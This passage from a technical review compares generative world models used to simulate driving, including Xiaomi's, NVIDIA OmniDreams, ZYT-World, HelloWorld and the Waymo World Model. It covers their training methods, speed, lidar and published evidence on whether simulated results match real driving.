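HelloWorld uses two training methods to prepare the model to continue its own imperfect video. The simpler one damages the earlier frames by adding noise, degrading their appearance or distorting shapes, and trains the model to predict the real next frames. If a kerb is slightly bent in the damaged frames and straight in the real ones that follow, the model learns to correct the bend instead of extending it.

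Unlike random damage, the model's own mistakes tend to follow patterns, such as gradually widening the road. The developers therefore also have the model generate a stretch of video and train it to continue from there. They treat the generated stretch as fixed input, which reduces computation because training doesn't trace errors back through it. HelloWorld's published results don't show how much either technique helps.

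*HorizonDrive* does measure the effect of a related method. In Self Forcing, which NVIDIA used for OmniDreams, a slow teacher model corrects a fast student model's video. The teacher can evaluate only as much video as it can generate in one go, and doubling that length roughly quadruples the computation its attention requires. HorizonDrive's developers wanted the teacher to cover longer runs by extending its own video piece by piece, but an ordinary teacher also drifts when it does this.

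They therefore trained the teacher first. It generated long runs from real starting frames, then learned to predict the real recording from its own damaged frames. Training began with late frames, where the damage was worst, and moved towards earlier ones, which needed finer corrections. They then used the teacher to train the student, which generates ten frames at a time in four denoising steps.

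When neither model started from this recovery training, the student's videos had an FVD of 141.9. Giving the training only to the student reduced FVD to 128.8, only to the teacher to 107.5, and to both to 93.0. The teacher's stability evidently matters more, since a student can't learn to stay on course from a teacher that drifts. These scores cover videos of about 20 seconds. The developers also show videos of a minute or more, but only as examples.

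### How Xiaomi makes 45-second videos

Xiaomi's model has about 5 billion parameters and generates video in short groups of frames. Its causal design means that each group can depend only on what the simulator would know at that point:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, w₁, …, wᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th group of frames and wᵢ is the scene layout for that group. The full version also includes the camera positions, a starting picture and a text prompt. The formula excludes later layouts as well as later frames. HelloWorld doesn't fully meet this condition, because part of its network processes the layout for a whole stretch of video at once. If that layout includes a car that will cut in two seconds later, the current frame could already contain a hint of it, and the policy could react to the car before any driver would know about it.

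Long runs also use a lot of memory. Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every patch of every earlier picture. The key is a list of numbers that helps the network find the patch, and the value holds its content. In four out of five of the layers that look back in time, Xiaomi instead adds everything up in a single table:

S = Σ vₙ kₙᵀ

where kₙ and vₙ are the key and value of patch n. To recall something, the network multiplies S by a query q. (Xiaomi adds learned weights that control what goes into the table and what comes out.) The table stays the same size however long the drive lasts. If the keys all have length one and are at right angles to each other, the query q = kₙ returns exactly vₙ. But keys of 128 numbers, for example, allow only 128 such directions, so the contents of thousands of patches inevitably mix. The remaining layers keep ordinary attention, which can still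 retrieve precise details.

The table reduces the stored history in those layers by more than 97% and cuts the network's time per group from 2.30 to 1.74 seconds on one processor. Picture quality falls slightly. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is like FVD but for single pictures, rises from 37.2 to 38.1.

The seven-camera videos of up to 45 seconds also depend on a 3D reconstruction. A separate network, WorldRec 2.0, turns the original recording into a Gaussian splatting scene in one pass, without the usual long fitting process. Software renders this scene from the car's new position, and the video model uses the rendering as a guide while it repairs flaws and fills gaps. Xiaomi trained the model on some renderings with faded cars, holes in the background and wrong depths so that it could handle poor ones. Lane markings and signs stay recognisable in the 45-second examples, but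 Xiaomi gives no score for this. The examples are also weak evidence of how long the model could keep a street consistent without the reconstruction.

ZYT uses reconstructions only in training. It rebuilt recorded drives in 3D and rendered each one along a different path. The model was given these renderings as its memory of the place and trained to produce the real recording. Waymo used a similar method for Sensor2Sensor. During a simulation, ZYT-World retrieves up to four stored views recorded nearby and uses them to restore signs and parked cars. This could reduce Genie 3's problem with real locations, but so far ZYT has shown only examples of return visits and has not reported how accurately the model restores a place.

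### Why seven cameras run at four frames a second

Distillation cut HelloWorld's denoising steps from 20 to four and made denoising 9.9 times as fast. Generation as a whole became only 4.6 times as fast, because compressing the inputs and turning the result back into pictures still took about 32 seconds. On eight processors, a 6.1-second clip from seven cameras still takes 78 seconds to generate, nearly 13 times the clip's length.

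ZYT also reduced 40 denoising steps to one and replaced a decoder of 555 million parameters with one of 19 million, which runs about 60 times as fast. It switched much of the arithmetic to 8-bit numbers and split the work between two processors. *ZYT-World* reports a speedup of 107.7 times for the generating network alone, but a user has to wait for all seven camera views. The simulator generates these at four frames a second on two processors, or 28 images a second in total.

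ZYT calls this real time, but doesn't specify whether the figure refers to ordinary video frames or compressed ones, each of which represents four ordinary frames. Its training video has ten frames a second, so if the figure refers to ordinary frames, simulating a ten-second drive takes 25 seconds. If it refers to compressed frames, the simulator is faster than real time.

The fast version is also less accurate. ZYT ran an object detector on the generated videos and on the matching real ones, and scored how well the detections agreed. The score fell from 0.712 for the slow model to 0.581 for the fast one, or by 18%. ZYT emphasises that several measures of picture quality stay within 11% of the slow model's, but the detection score is arguably more important, because driving software has to detect objects too. The small decoder also makes text harder to read. In a test with real video, it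 scored 0.33 for legible text, against 0.47 for the large decoder, which could matter for reading a temporary speed limit.

### Scores on nuScenes

nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second drives filmed with six cameras, allows a rough comparison of the longer videos:

| Model | Cameras | Frames | FID (lower is better) | FVD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0 | 1 | 211 | 25.6 | 125.7 |
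| Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0 | 6 | 211 | 58.9 | 203.8 |
| HorizonDrive | 1 | 211 | 13.8 | 93.0 |
| HelloWorld | not stated | not stated | 17.8 | 88.1 |

Xiaomi reports that its single-camera videos have the best (lowest) FVD of the autoregressive generators it compared, at 125.74 against 126.86 for the runner-up. Three of the four rival scores in that comparison are identical to ones in *HorizonDrive*. The comparison omits HorizonDrive's own score of 93.0, which is better than Xiaomi's.

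Each team calculated its own scores, so small differences mean little. But quality drops a lot when Xiaomi's model goes from one camera to six, and Xiaomi's driving software needs several cameras. Neither FID nor FVD measures whether the generated cars are in the right places.

### Xiaomi's driving software in the simulator

Xiaomi connected the simulator to its own driving software and tested six versions of its driving policy. It gives results for two faults, hazardous lane changes and late braking. For both, the simulator ranked the six versions in the same order as tests with real cars, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. (Xiaomi doesn't explain the minus signs. Presumably one of the two measures rises as the driving improves and the other falls.)

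This is more than Waymo or Wayve has published, but six versions are very few. By a standard calculation, the true value of the first correlation could be from about 0.24 to 0.99. Xiaomi also presents the two faults as examples and gives no results for others. If each version was better than the one before, even a crude simulator might have ranked them correctly. A harder test would compare versions of similar overall quality that fail in different ways.

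Ordinary fleet recordings contain few crashes, so Xiaomi also trained the simulator on about 78,000 clips of collisions and other rare events, about 0.6% of its training clips. The rare-event clips came from public footage, video generators and simulators with hand-built graphics. In the published examples, rocks roll onto a mountain road, and a car runs into the back of another. Xiaomi made these examples with an earlier, slower version of the model and left the crash clips out of the last training stage, so the fast version used to test the driving software may simulate crashes less well.

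In a separate experiment, Xiaomi trained a policy inside the simulator by reinforcement learning. The policy gained points for progress and lost them for collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable driving and getting too close to a collision. The last of these penalties was

r = −max(0, min(1, (3 − t) / 1.5))

where t is the number of seconds until a collision if nobody changes speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has t = 2, so it loses two-thirds of a point. Above three seconds it loses nothing.

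In 1,000 test scenes, also in the simulator, the trained policy collided in four (0.4%), and the better of two policies without this training collided in 12 (1.2%). Two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 8% of the time.

One of Xiaomi's examples also raises doubts about how realistically the simulated traffic behaves. The untrained policy waits behind a stopped car until another vehicle hits it from behind, while the trained policy moves out and passes. As with the rear collisions in NVIDIA's tests, the vehicle behind may have been unable to brake. If so, reinforcement learning would teach the policy to avoid waiting, even when waiting is right.

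### World models in the data centre and in the car

In all these tests, the world model runs in a data centre and generates pictures for separate driving software. Xiaomi also uses its model as part of the driving policy itself. A company that announces a "world model" for its cars could mean either use, and the two have very different requirements.

A simulator has to produce complete pictures for every camera, but it can use many processors and run slowly if necessary. Xiaomi's seven-camera simulator runs on eight processors. A model in the car has to work within a fraction of a second on the car's own computer, but it can skip the pictures, as NVIDIA's world-action model can. Its errors can also affect how the car drives, while errors in a data-centre simulator spoil a test.

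To use the world model in the car, Xiaomi feeds it five recent frames from the front camera and takes the network's internal values before they become a picture. A planner combines these with recent pictures from four cameras and the car's own motion. It proposes several paths for the next four seconds, scores them for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the best.

Xiaomi tested the planner with and without the world model on NAVSIM, a public benchmark that scores planned paths, keeping the rest of the planner, its training data and the amount of training the same. This isolates the world model's contribution better than NVIDIA's comparison with Alpamayo 1.5. With the world model, the overall score rose from 94.9 to 95.3 out of 100. The score for progress rose from 92.8 to 93.6, but the score for keeping a safe time to collision fell from 97.0 to 96.6, so the planner may drive slightly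 more aggressively.

The gain is small, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* doesn't report how fast this planner runs on a car's computer. Xiaomi also doesn't say that its customers' cars use the planner.

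## How does Waymo's model differ from the others?

Most features of the Waymo World Model have counterparts in other simulators. The table compares it with eight of them. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* and *HelloWorld* contain far more technical detail than Waymo's announcement. Most public information about Wayve's GAIA-3 comes from press accounts that leave several points unclear.

| Model | Starting point | Sensors generated | Controls | Speed | Closed loop | Main use | Openness | Published validation |
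|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo World Model | Genie 3 (general) | cameras and lidar | driving actions, scene layout, text | one variant in real time | probably | testing; training not confirmed | blog post | none |
| NVIDIA OmniDreams | Cosmos-Predict 2.5 (general) | one or four cameras | car's path, scene layout, text, first picture | real time | yes | testing; also adapted to drive | code and weights | ranks four policies as a reconstruction does |
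| Wayve GAIA-3 | unclear | cameras | car's path | unclear | unclear | testing | closed | agreement with road results claimed, no figure |
| Tesla's simulator | not disclosed | several cameras | driving actions, added road users | nearly real time | yes | testing | talks only | none |
| Waabi World | own recordings, rebuilt in 3D | cameras and lidar | rebuilt objects in new scenes | nearly real time | yes | testing | closed | 99.7% average match with paired real drives |
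| comma.ai's simulator | customers' driving video | two camera views | car's movement, later frames | faster than real time | yes | training | research paper; driving software is open | trained policies tried by 500 users |
| HelloWorld | Cosmos-Predict 2.5 (general) | seven cameras, then lidar | car's path, map, boxes, text | slower than real time | shown in examples | making data, testing | technical report | errors in pictures, path and lidar |
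| ZYT-World | Wan (general) | seven cameras | car's movement, roads, traffic | four frames a second | designed for it | testing | technical report | object detections compared with real video |
| Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0 | Wan (general) | seven cameras | scene layout, text, first picture | needs eight processors | yes | testing, training, planning | technical report | ranks six policies as road tests do, for two faults |

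NVIDIA's newer simulator, from November 2026, also generates lidar.

Waymo has published accuracy figures for a related system, Sensor2Sensor, which converts ordinary video into Waymo's sensor data. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 three-second recordings from a car with an ordinary camera on its front-left bumper. The model generated the eight roof cameras' views and the lidar scan from the bumper video. The researchers scored the lidar by Chamfer distance, the average distance from each point in one point cloud to the nearest point in the other. Sensor2Sensor scored 8.68, a 13% improvement on the 10.02 scored by an earlier generator they had adapted to the task. This is the closest thing to a public accuracy test of Waymo's generated lidar, but it tests a different model from the Waymo World Model, and a generated scan can omit a pedestrian and still have a good average score.

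### Do most companies start from scratch?

In its announcement, Waymo wrote that most simulation models in the industry are "trained from scratch based on only the on-road data they collect", and contrasted this with Genie 3's broad knowledge.

The published models don't fit this description. OmniDreams and HelloWorld both began as Cosmos-Predict 2.5, and the Xiaomi, ZYT and HorizonDrive models began as versions of Wan. All five appeared after Waymo's post, but researchers had already been adapting general models to driving for two years by then. *DriveDreamer-2* and *Vista* (both 2024) built on Stable Video Diffusion, a general model that animates a still picture. *GEM* started from the same model and trained it on 3,211 hours of driving, 1,000 hours of people filming their own activities and 27 hours of drone flights. In 2025, NVIDIA adapted its own general model to driving in Cosmos-Drive-Dreams.

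Unlike Waymo, which adapted Genie 3, the AI lab of the French car-parts supplier Valeo trained its driving world model from scratch. The lab's researchers, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), write in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* that most recent driving world models adapt general video models.

Waymo was writing about the industry, though, and much of the published work is academic. comma.ai's simulator learned from customers' driving video, which seems to match Waymo's description, and Tesla has not disclosed how it trained its simulator. Waymo may be right about the models that companies keep private, but its claim is wrong about the published ones, and starting from general video doesn't set Waymo apart.

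Even driving models trained "from scratch" usually rely on some general video. Besnier and colleagues trained their generator only on driving video, but took the component that compresses and restores the images from Wan, a general video model. *MagicDrive-V2* (2024) likewise took its compressor from CogVideoX, another general model.

### Does general video help with events a fleet never saw?

Waymo uses Genie 3 mainly because it lets engineers simulate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded. This claim is plausible because a model that has already learned how an elephant walks from wildlife films, for example, only has to learn to place one on a road.

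Researchers could test the idea properly by training the same network twice on the same driving data, starting once from a general model and once from random values, and then comparing the two versions on a kind of event missing from that data. No published driving experiment appears to do this.

*Vid2World* (2025) comes closest in design, but it uses videos of a robot arm. It turned a general video model into an interactive one, then repeated the training with the same network and data but random starting values. After 30,000 training steps, the version with random starting values was far worse than every pretrained version, and its pictures were useless. Its FVD was 1,768.8, and its PSNR was 8.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 38% of the full brightness range.

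That looks like a network that had barely begun to learn. Besnier and colleagues, who also started from random values, needed about 156,000 steps to train on 10 million clips, even with their largest batches. *Vid2World* therefore shows that general pretraining saves a lot of training, but not that a model without it would still be worse if trained long enough.

Besnier and colleagues provide the best evidence that general video isn't necessary for good scores on ordinary driving. They trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on 5,500 hours of driving from 28 countries, then fine-tuned the two largest on nuScenes. Each model had to generate the next 2.5 seconds of video from one picture. The largest achieved an FVD of 25.5, against 89.4 for Vista and 158.5 for GEM. Size doesn't explain the whole gap, because a version with 1.1 billion parameters scored 28.5.

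However, the comparison isn't controlled, because the models differ in their driving data and compressors. Besnier and colleagues also fine-tuned every parameter, whereas they describe Vista and GEM as using less compute-intensive methods that adjust only some. FVD scores also depend heavily on who calculates them. When Hassan and colleagues ran Vista's published code on nuScenes, they got 167.7, almost twice the figure of 89.4.

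In another experiment, Besnier and colleagues kept the number of training clips fixed but drew them from less and less footage. With a 135-million-parameter model, cutting the footage from 5,500 hours to 55 raised the error on unseen clips by only about 4%. Variety may still matter for rare events, which barely affect the average error. If one test clip in 100,000 contains an elephant and the model's error on that clip doubles, the average rises by a thousandth of one percent. FVD has much the same weakness, so a good score on nuScenes is little evidence that a model handles rare events well.

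Several other studies show that both general video and driving video are useful. In *DriveDreamer-2*, replacing a general image model with a general video model improved FVD by almost 70%, so general knowledge of motion helps. Both versions had general pretraining, so this doesn't show how well a model trained only on driving data would have done. In *DriveLaW* (2025), training the video generator on driving raised the score of a planner that used it by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale. *Vista* reports that Stable Video Diffusion produced implausible movement in traffic before it was adapted for driving.

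Adaptation can require little driving video. *MAD* (2026) adapted general models using 139 hours of it for the part that predicts motion. But a good general model isn't always a good starting point. *MagicDrive-V2* first tried to adapt one called Open-Sora, and both the pictures and the control were poor. It eventually trained a model from scratch with a different compressor. The paper attributes much of the earlier failure to the old compressor, so this wasn't a clean test of pretraining.

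The evidence on rare events is thin and rather discouraging. *StressDream* (2026) used Vista to generate dangerous situations for testing driving policies. Vista's training already included general video, but the study found that further training on relevant recordings, including a collection made for predicting collisions, was important for generating plausible crashes. Genie 3 is much newer and may need less of this further training. Still, training on many internet videos of crashes doesn't necessarily enable a model to simulate one from a particular car's viewpoint.

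Some Waymo researchers have doubts about entirely generated scenarios. Wang and colleagues write that these often have a "critical plausibility gap", meaning that objects move in physically impossible ways, and that their sensor data are too unrealistic for validation. They argue for converting real videos instead. They don't direct this criticism at the World Model, but its tornado and elephant scenes are of the same kind.

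Waymo could use snow to run the missing test of whether starting from Genie 3 helps. It could leave every snowy drive out of the post-training data, train one model from Genie 3 and another from random values until neither improves, and compare both models' output with the real snowy drives it set aside. Either result would be more useful than more examples of generated animals.

### What can't video teach a lidar model?

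General video can teach a model what spray behind a lorry looks like. It can't teach the model how a particular lidar responds to spray. The strength of a returning laser pulse is roughly proportional to

ρ e^(−2αR) / R²

where ρ is how strongly the surface reflects the laser, R is its distance, and α is how much light each metre of air removes. The 2 is there because the pulse travels both ways. If spray raises α to 0.02 per metre (an invented figure), the return from a car 50 metres away falls to about 14% of its strength in clear air. A sensitive lidar may still detect the car, while a weaker one misses it. The droplets also reflect some light themselves, so the sensor may report points in mid-air, depending on how its software handles several returns from one pulse.

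A video of the same lorry shows a grey cloud, but it doesn't contain the lidar's detection threshold or its rule for choosing between returns. The lidar images that Wang and colleagues generate have four values for each laser direction: the distance, the strength of the return, whether the pulse came back at all, and its elongation (how much it was stretched out in time), which has no equivalent in ordinary video.

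A model can learn these responses only from the sensor's own recordings or from a physical model of the sensor. HelloWorld's developers generated a lidar scan for a street in light fog, but they caution that it isn't a measured simulation of fog, and they have no real scan to compare it with. Waymo has recorded plenty of rain and spray with its own lidar, but its model presumably has to extrapolate from milder conditions to simulate a tornado full of dust.

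### An elephant without a box

Training a model to follow a scene layout can also interfere with the general knowledge it started with. Cosmos may well have been able to generate a realistically moving elephant, but OmniDreams had learned to base movement on the layout's boxes. An animal painted into the first picture without a box therefore often moved oddly, until NVIDIA trained a version with the boxes of moving road users, but not parked cars, removed at random. NVIDIA gives no success rate for this version.

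This solution gives up some control. An engineer can use a box to make a pedestrian step out exactly 20 metres ahead. Without a box, the network determines where the elephant appears, so two versions of the driving software may encounter it in different places. HelloWorld has a similar problem and acknowledges that no rule guarantees which input takes precedence when text, path and layout conflict.

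Waymo attributes its long-tail scenes, such as the one with an elephant, to language control. Its announcement doesn't mention whether engineers can also use a scene layout to position the elephant, which they would need to do to repeat a test precisely.

### Is Waymo's model only for offline use?

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* groups the Waymo World Model with earlier generative driving models such as GAIA-2 and Vista, and says OmniDreams differs from all of them because it is "built for closed-loop interactivity rather than offline rollout". An offline rollout is a video generated along a path fixed in advance.

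This classification is probably wrong about Waymo. It may have been made because the words "closed loop" don't appear in Waymo's announcement. But Waymo describes "a responsive simulator that adheres to specific driving inputs", and the announcement's opening clip shows the Waymo Driver avoiding a wrong-way car in images from a real-time variant of the model. In August, two months after NVIDIA's paper, Waymo linked the phrase "closed-loop simulation" to the announcement.

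A simulator can run in real time without a closed loop. A model that takes ten seconds to generate a ten-second video runs in real time, but if the car's path was fixed at the start, the driving software can't affect what happens. The four-camera OmniDreams runs slower than real time on a single processor, yet its loop is still closed because the simulated clock pauses until the images are ready. To establish whether its own loop is closed, Waymo would have to disclose how many frames its model generates before it accepts a new action, and whether the Driver was choosing its actions live in the opening clip.

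HelloWorld's developers set a stricter standard, under which a validated closed loop also needs a model of how commands move the car, other road users that react to it, and measured results with a driving policy in control. AlpaSim provides physics and traffic programs for OmniDreams, and NVIDIA has published policy results, although the traffic may not react very realistically. Waymo's announcement does not cover any of these three requirements.

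*NVIDIA OmniDreams* also notes that its model, unlike Waymo's, works with a published simulator and a published driving policy. Outsiders can therefore run the loop themselves and test how well the model responds.

### Lidar, Genie and a driverless fleet

Waymo's combination of cameras and lidar is useful but not unique. Waabi simulates both from reconstructions, NVIDIA's November model generates both together, and HelloWorld adds lidar after generating the images. Generating both in one network doesn't have to make the images much worse. When Wang and colleagues added lidar to their image generator, FID rose only from 6.20 to 6.47.

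Waymo's model is built on Genie 3, which Google does not appear to have released for others to post-train. Any company can download and adapt Cosmos or Wan. Waymo can also ask Genie 3's developers for advice, as NVIDIA can with Cosmos, which it develops itself. Nobody has published a comparison of Genie 3 and Cosmos on the same driving data, so it is unknown whether Genie 3 is the better starting point.

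Waymo's driverless fleet is its hardest advantage to copy. Its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week with the sensors that its model simulates. An event that happens once in 100,000 miles happens about 40 times a week, and each occurrence gives engineers a real drive to recreate in simulation. Tesla and comma.ai also receive recordings from large numbers of cars, but the people supervising those cars tend to take over at the most informative moment, after which the recording no longer shows what the software would have done. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, so their recordings usually contain the software's whole response. Engineers can use these recordings for paired tests like Waabi's, including in rain and spray, whose effects on lidar a model can't learn from general video.

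## Do results in a generated world predict behaviour on the road?

A company that calls its simulator realistic could mean that the generated pictures look real, that the driving policy reacts to them as it would to real pictures, or that the policy fails as often in the simulator as on the road. The last claim matters most for safety and is the hardest to prove.

A simulator can produce convincing pictures and still give wrong results. Suppose it draws pedestrians at night with slightly too much contrast, which no viewer would notice. The policy detects each pedestrian 0.2 seconds earlier than it would on a real street, so at 15 metres a second it starts braking three metres sooner. In most tests this doesn't change whether the car hits the pedestrian, because it has either plenty of room to stop or far too little. But when a pedestrian steps out near the limit of the stopping distance,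 the simulated car stops two metres short, while the real car would have hit them.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call this kind of error false confidence. The opposite error, a false alarm, occurs when the car fails in simulation but would have coped on the road. They reviewed 235 studies of the sim-to-real gap and sorted the measurements into four types: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used more than one type, and three used all four. Only 34 measured safety outcomes. Researchers therefore know a good deal about how simulated pictures differ from real ones, but much less about which differences change test results.

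### Realistic video that ignores the steering

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, measured appearance and control separately in two academic world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They gave each model 400 nuScenes clips, spread evenly over eight kinds of manoeuvre, and a path for the car to follow. Another network then estimated from the generated video which manoeuvre the car had made and where it had gone.

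| Measurement | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Runs with the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Runs that ended within 3 m of the right place | 8% | 28% |
| Longest run with an average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video is slightly more realistic by FVD, but Epona follows commands much better, so choosing between them by FVD would mean picking the worse simulator. The network that estimated the paths is off by 0.77 metres on average on real video, which explains some of the error but not the difference between the models.

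Both models exceed the limit of 1.8 metres, half the width of an American lane, too soon for most braking tests. A car that slows from 15 metres per second at a gentle 3 metres per second squared takes five seconds to stop, and by then even Epona's car could be in the wrong lane. Newer models probably do better. HelloWorld's typical reported error is 1.9 metres over ten seconds, although it was measured differently.

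DrivingGen, a benchmark for driving world models, gives similar evidence. Its results show a trade-off between how good the video looks and how reliably things in it move, according to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026). The benchmark compared academic models such as Vista and GEM, according to *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), so its results don't show how companies' private simulators would score. Zeng and Dong (2026) also warn in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* that better-looking video does not necessarily lead to safer driving in a closed loop.

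Oefinger and colleagues explain poor control in a way that also applies to newer models. A world model trained on recordings of people driving learns what usually follows an action *when a person chose that action*. People brake hard mostly when something is in front of them. If a policy brakes hard on an empty road, the model has few examples to draw on and might even generate an obstacle, because hard braking and obstacles go together in its training data. A policy that is about to fail tends to do things that a careful human driver seldom does, so the model is least reliable in the moments that decide the test.

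Engineers can reduce this problem by recording unusual driving on a closed track, or by adding crash footage as Xiaomi did. They can also find out which actions are rare in the training data and distrust the results when a policy chooses them.

### Five levels of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues propose five successive levels that a world model should meet before anyone treats its test results as safety evidence. At level 0, the video only has to look plausible. At level 1, changing the action must change the scene accordingly. At level 2, the developers declare the conditions and run length for which the simulator is valid, and the simulator must detect and reject anything else. Level 3 adds a way to tell whether the simulator or the policy caused a failure. At level 4, the developers must show that, within the declared conditions, policies that do well in simulation also do well in reality.

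Making a video generator refuse a test is unusual, because it normally produces a picture whatever the input. If an engineer requests a drive through a snowstorm at 70 miles an hour from a model trained almost entirely on dry city streets, the model will still return a video, and there may be no visible sign that it is a guess. The researchers suggest several ways to detect such guesses, including running several models and distrusting the scene if they disagree. Comparing models catches some guesses, but models trained on the same footage may all make the same mistake.

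Engineers can measure a generative model's sim-to-real gap when they have a real drive to compare with. They start the model from a recorded drive, run the same software and compare the outcome with what the real car did. The top level of the ladder depends on comparisons of this kind. Oefinger and colleagues also argue that the gap is "immeasurable", because no recording exists of the futures the model invents. That is too strong as a general claim, but it holds where there is no real drive to compare with, which includes much of the long tail.

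### How well do world models know physics?

*WorldBench* (2026) tests one physical idea at a time. A model receives the beginning of a video, such as one of a ball about to bounce, and generates the rest. The score is the area where the predicted and true objects overlap, divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

Cosmos-2, a 2-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, scored 0.19 for a bouncing ball. For a square object predicted at the right size, that score would mean a sideways error of about two-thirds of the object's width. Cosmos-2 did much better in a test with columns, scoring 0.70. Longer predictions were worse, and an earlier 7-billion-parameter model's score for the bouncing ball fell from 0.37 over 33 frames to 0.16 over 121.

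These are general models in simple scenes, and OmniDreams started from a later version of Cosmos. AlpaSim and the scene layout also determine most of the movement in OmniDreams. The model's own accuracy on physics matters most for objects that have no box in the layout, such as a ladder that falls off a van and slides across two lanes. Companies say they need generative simulators for scenes like this.

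*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 works on world models with what a traditional simulator can do. It found that world models can already replace traditional simulators for some kinds of interaction and control, but cannot guarantee that a scene obeys physical laws or that a long run is reproducible. A more basic shortcoming, and the most neglected, is that other software usually can't query a running model for an object's position or physical properties. Only six of the 163 papers that presented a working model supported such queries.

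A test can't produce a result without the positions of the car and other road users. In CARLA, a program can look up the distance between the car and a cyclist at any moment. NVIDIA's AlpaSim stores positions separately from the generated picture, so the two may not match. If the model draws a cyclist half a metre to the left of its recorded position, the driving policy may steer safely round the cyclist in the picture while AlpaSim records a collision.

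### NVIDIA's test with four policies

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* examines how driving policies behave as well as how the generated images look. The researchers ran four policies through 501 recorded scenes for 20 seconds each, once with camera images from OmniDreams and once with images from NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction-based simulator. AlpaSim supplied the same traffic, physics and starting positions both times, so any difference in the results came from the images.

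Four driving policies ranked in the same order in OmniDreams and NuRec when compared by incidents, meaning collisions and departures from the road combined. The policy NVIDIA made from OmniDreams itself had the fewest, followed by Alpamayo 1.5 with four cameras, then two, then one. Because NVIDIA regards NuRec as a good stand-in for the road, it concludes that OmniDreams is "a faithful proxy of the real world" for comparing policies.

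The experiment is well designed to isolate the effect of the images, but the conclusion is much too strong for the evidence. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match one time in 24. The test was easier than that suggests, because three of the policies are the same model with different numbers of cameras, and almost any usable simulator should show that a car drives worse without its side views. If the order of those three is predictable, only the fourth policy's position is uncertain, and a random guess would be right one time in four.

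Using the same traffic in both simulators also makes their results more likely to match. In NVIDIA's separate test of Alpamayo 1.5, most of the collisions were from behind, possibly because the following cars could not react. If the shared traffic program causes a large share of the incidents, the two simulators' results will match on those incidents even if their images differ.

A policy built from OmniDreams might have an advantage when tested in pictures that OmniDreams generates. The policy also came first in NuRec, so this advantage doesn't explain its rank, though it could have widened its lead in OmniDreams.

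A ranking is also a weaker result than a failure rate. If the four policies had incidents in 5, 8, 10 and 14% of the scenes in NuRec, and in 10, 16, 20 and 28% in OmniDreams (all invented figures), the order would match but every rate would be twice as high in OmniDreams. A developer could still use the ranking to choose between two versions, but not to decide whether a version is safe enough for passengers.

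*NVIDIA OmniDreams* counts an incident only if the car is within four metres of its path in the original recording. This is reasonable because NuRec's images are reliable only near that path, but it excludes crashes that happen after the car has moved further away. A policy that causes such crashes may therefore score better than it should. The rule also limits the comparison to the area where reconstruction works well and developers least need a generative model.

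NuRec is itself a simulator, so the comparison with OmniDreams predicts behaviour on the road only to the extent that NuRec matches real driving. NVIDIA tested whether the two simulators agree, but largely assumed that NuRec matches the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed research that combines several simulators, and caution that agreement between simulators does not establish agreement with physical tests. They also cite studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system.

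More policies would make a much better test. If ten independently developed policies ranked in nearly the same order in two simulators, the agreement would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But few policies can run in several simulators without changes. KE:SAI points out that existing fully open driving models either use a single benchmark or need separately tuned weights for each one. Its own policy ran on six benchmarks with the same weights, so it would suit such a comparison.

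### Far from the recorded path, and late in the run

NVIDIA also compared the two simulators' video when the car leaves the recorded path. It replayed every path the policies had driven in either simulator through both, then grouped the videos by the path's average distance from the original drive. Near the recorded path, OmniDreams and NuRec had similar FVD scores. As the distance grew, NuRec's score got worse quickly, while OmniDreams' score changed much less.

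This is good evidence for the main argument in favour of generative simulators, and the comparison is fair because both simulators replayed the same paths. But it is evidence only about appearance, because a street with a missing stop sign could have just as good an FVD.

OmniDreams has a different weakness, which is time. NVIDIA divided 20-second runs into four parts and scored each against the same collection of real video:

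| Part of the run | FVD, final training method | FVD, teacher with short clips only |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 seconds | 95.5 | 109.3 |
| 5–10 seconds | 151.0 | 183.0 |
| 10–15 seconds | 202.5 | 258.3 |
| 15–20 seconds | 268.4 | 409.2 |

The improved training helps, but the score in the last five seconds is still 2.8 times as high as at the start. NVIDIA writes that quality can stay decent even after minutes.

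A reconstruction therefore becomes less realistic as the car moves away from the recorded path, while OmniDreams becomes less realistic mainly as time passes. OmniDreams looks like the better choice for simulating a sudden swerve that is over in four seconds. A reconstruction may be safer to rely on when a car waits 20 seconds behind a school bus and then sets off, because the car has hardly moved. Engineers can also use the timing of failures to detect a loss of realism. If a policy fails three times as often in the last five seconds of a run as in the first five, and the traffic is no harder, less realistic images are a likely cause.

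### Comparing simulated drives with real ones

The most direct evidence comes from running the same software on the road and in a simulator. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reports a small experiment that tested one driving system in the real world, in an ordinary simulator, and in a version of that simulator whose images came from Gaussian splatting, the reconstruction technique that NuRec also uses. The system never completed the scenario in the ordinary simulator, but with the reconstructed images it completed every run, steered steadily and stayed closer to the path of the real drives.

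An engineer who had only the ordinary simulator would have concluded that the software did not work, when the problem was the simulator's images. The result also somewhat supports NVIDIA's assumption that a reconstruction can reasonably stand in for the road. But it is preliminary, and completing a drive both on the road and in simulation doesn't show that the simulator would reveal a real failure.

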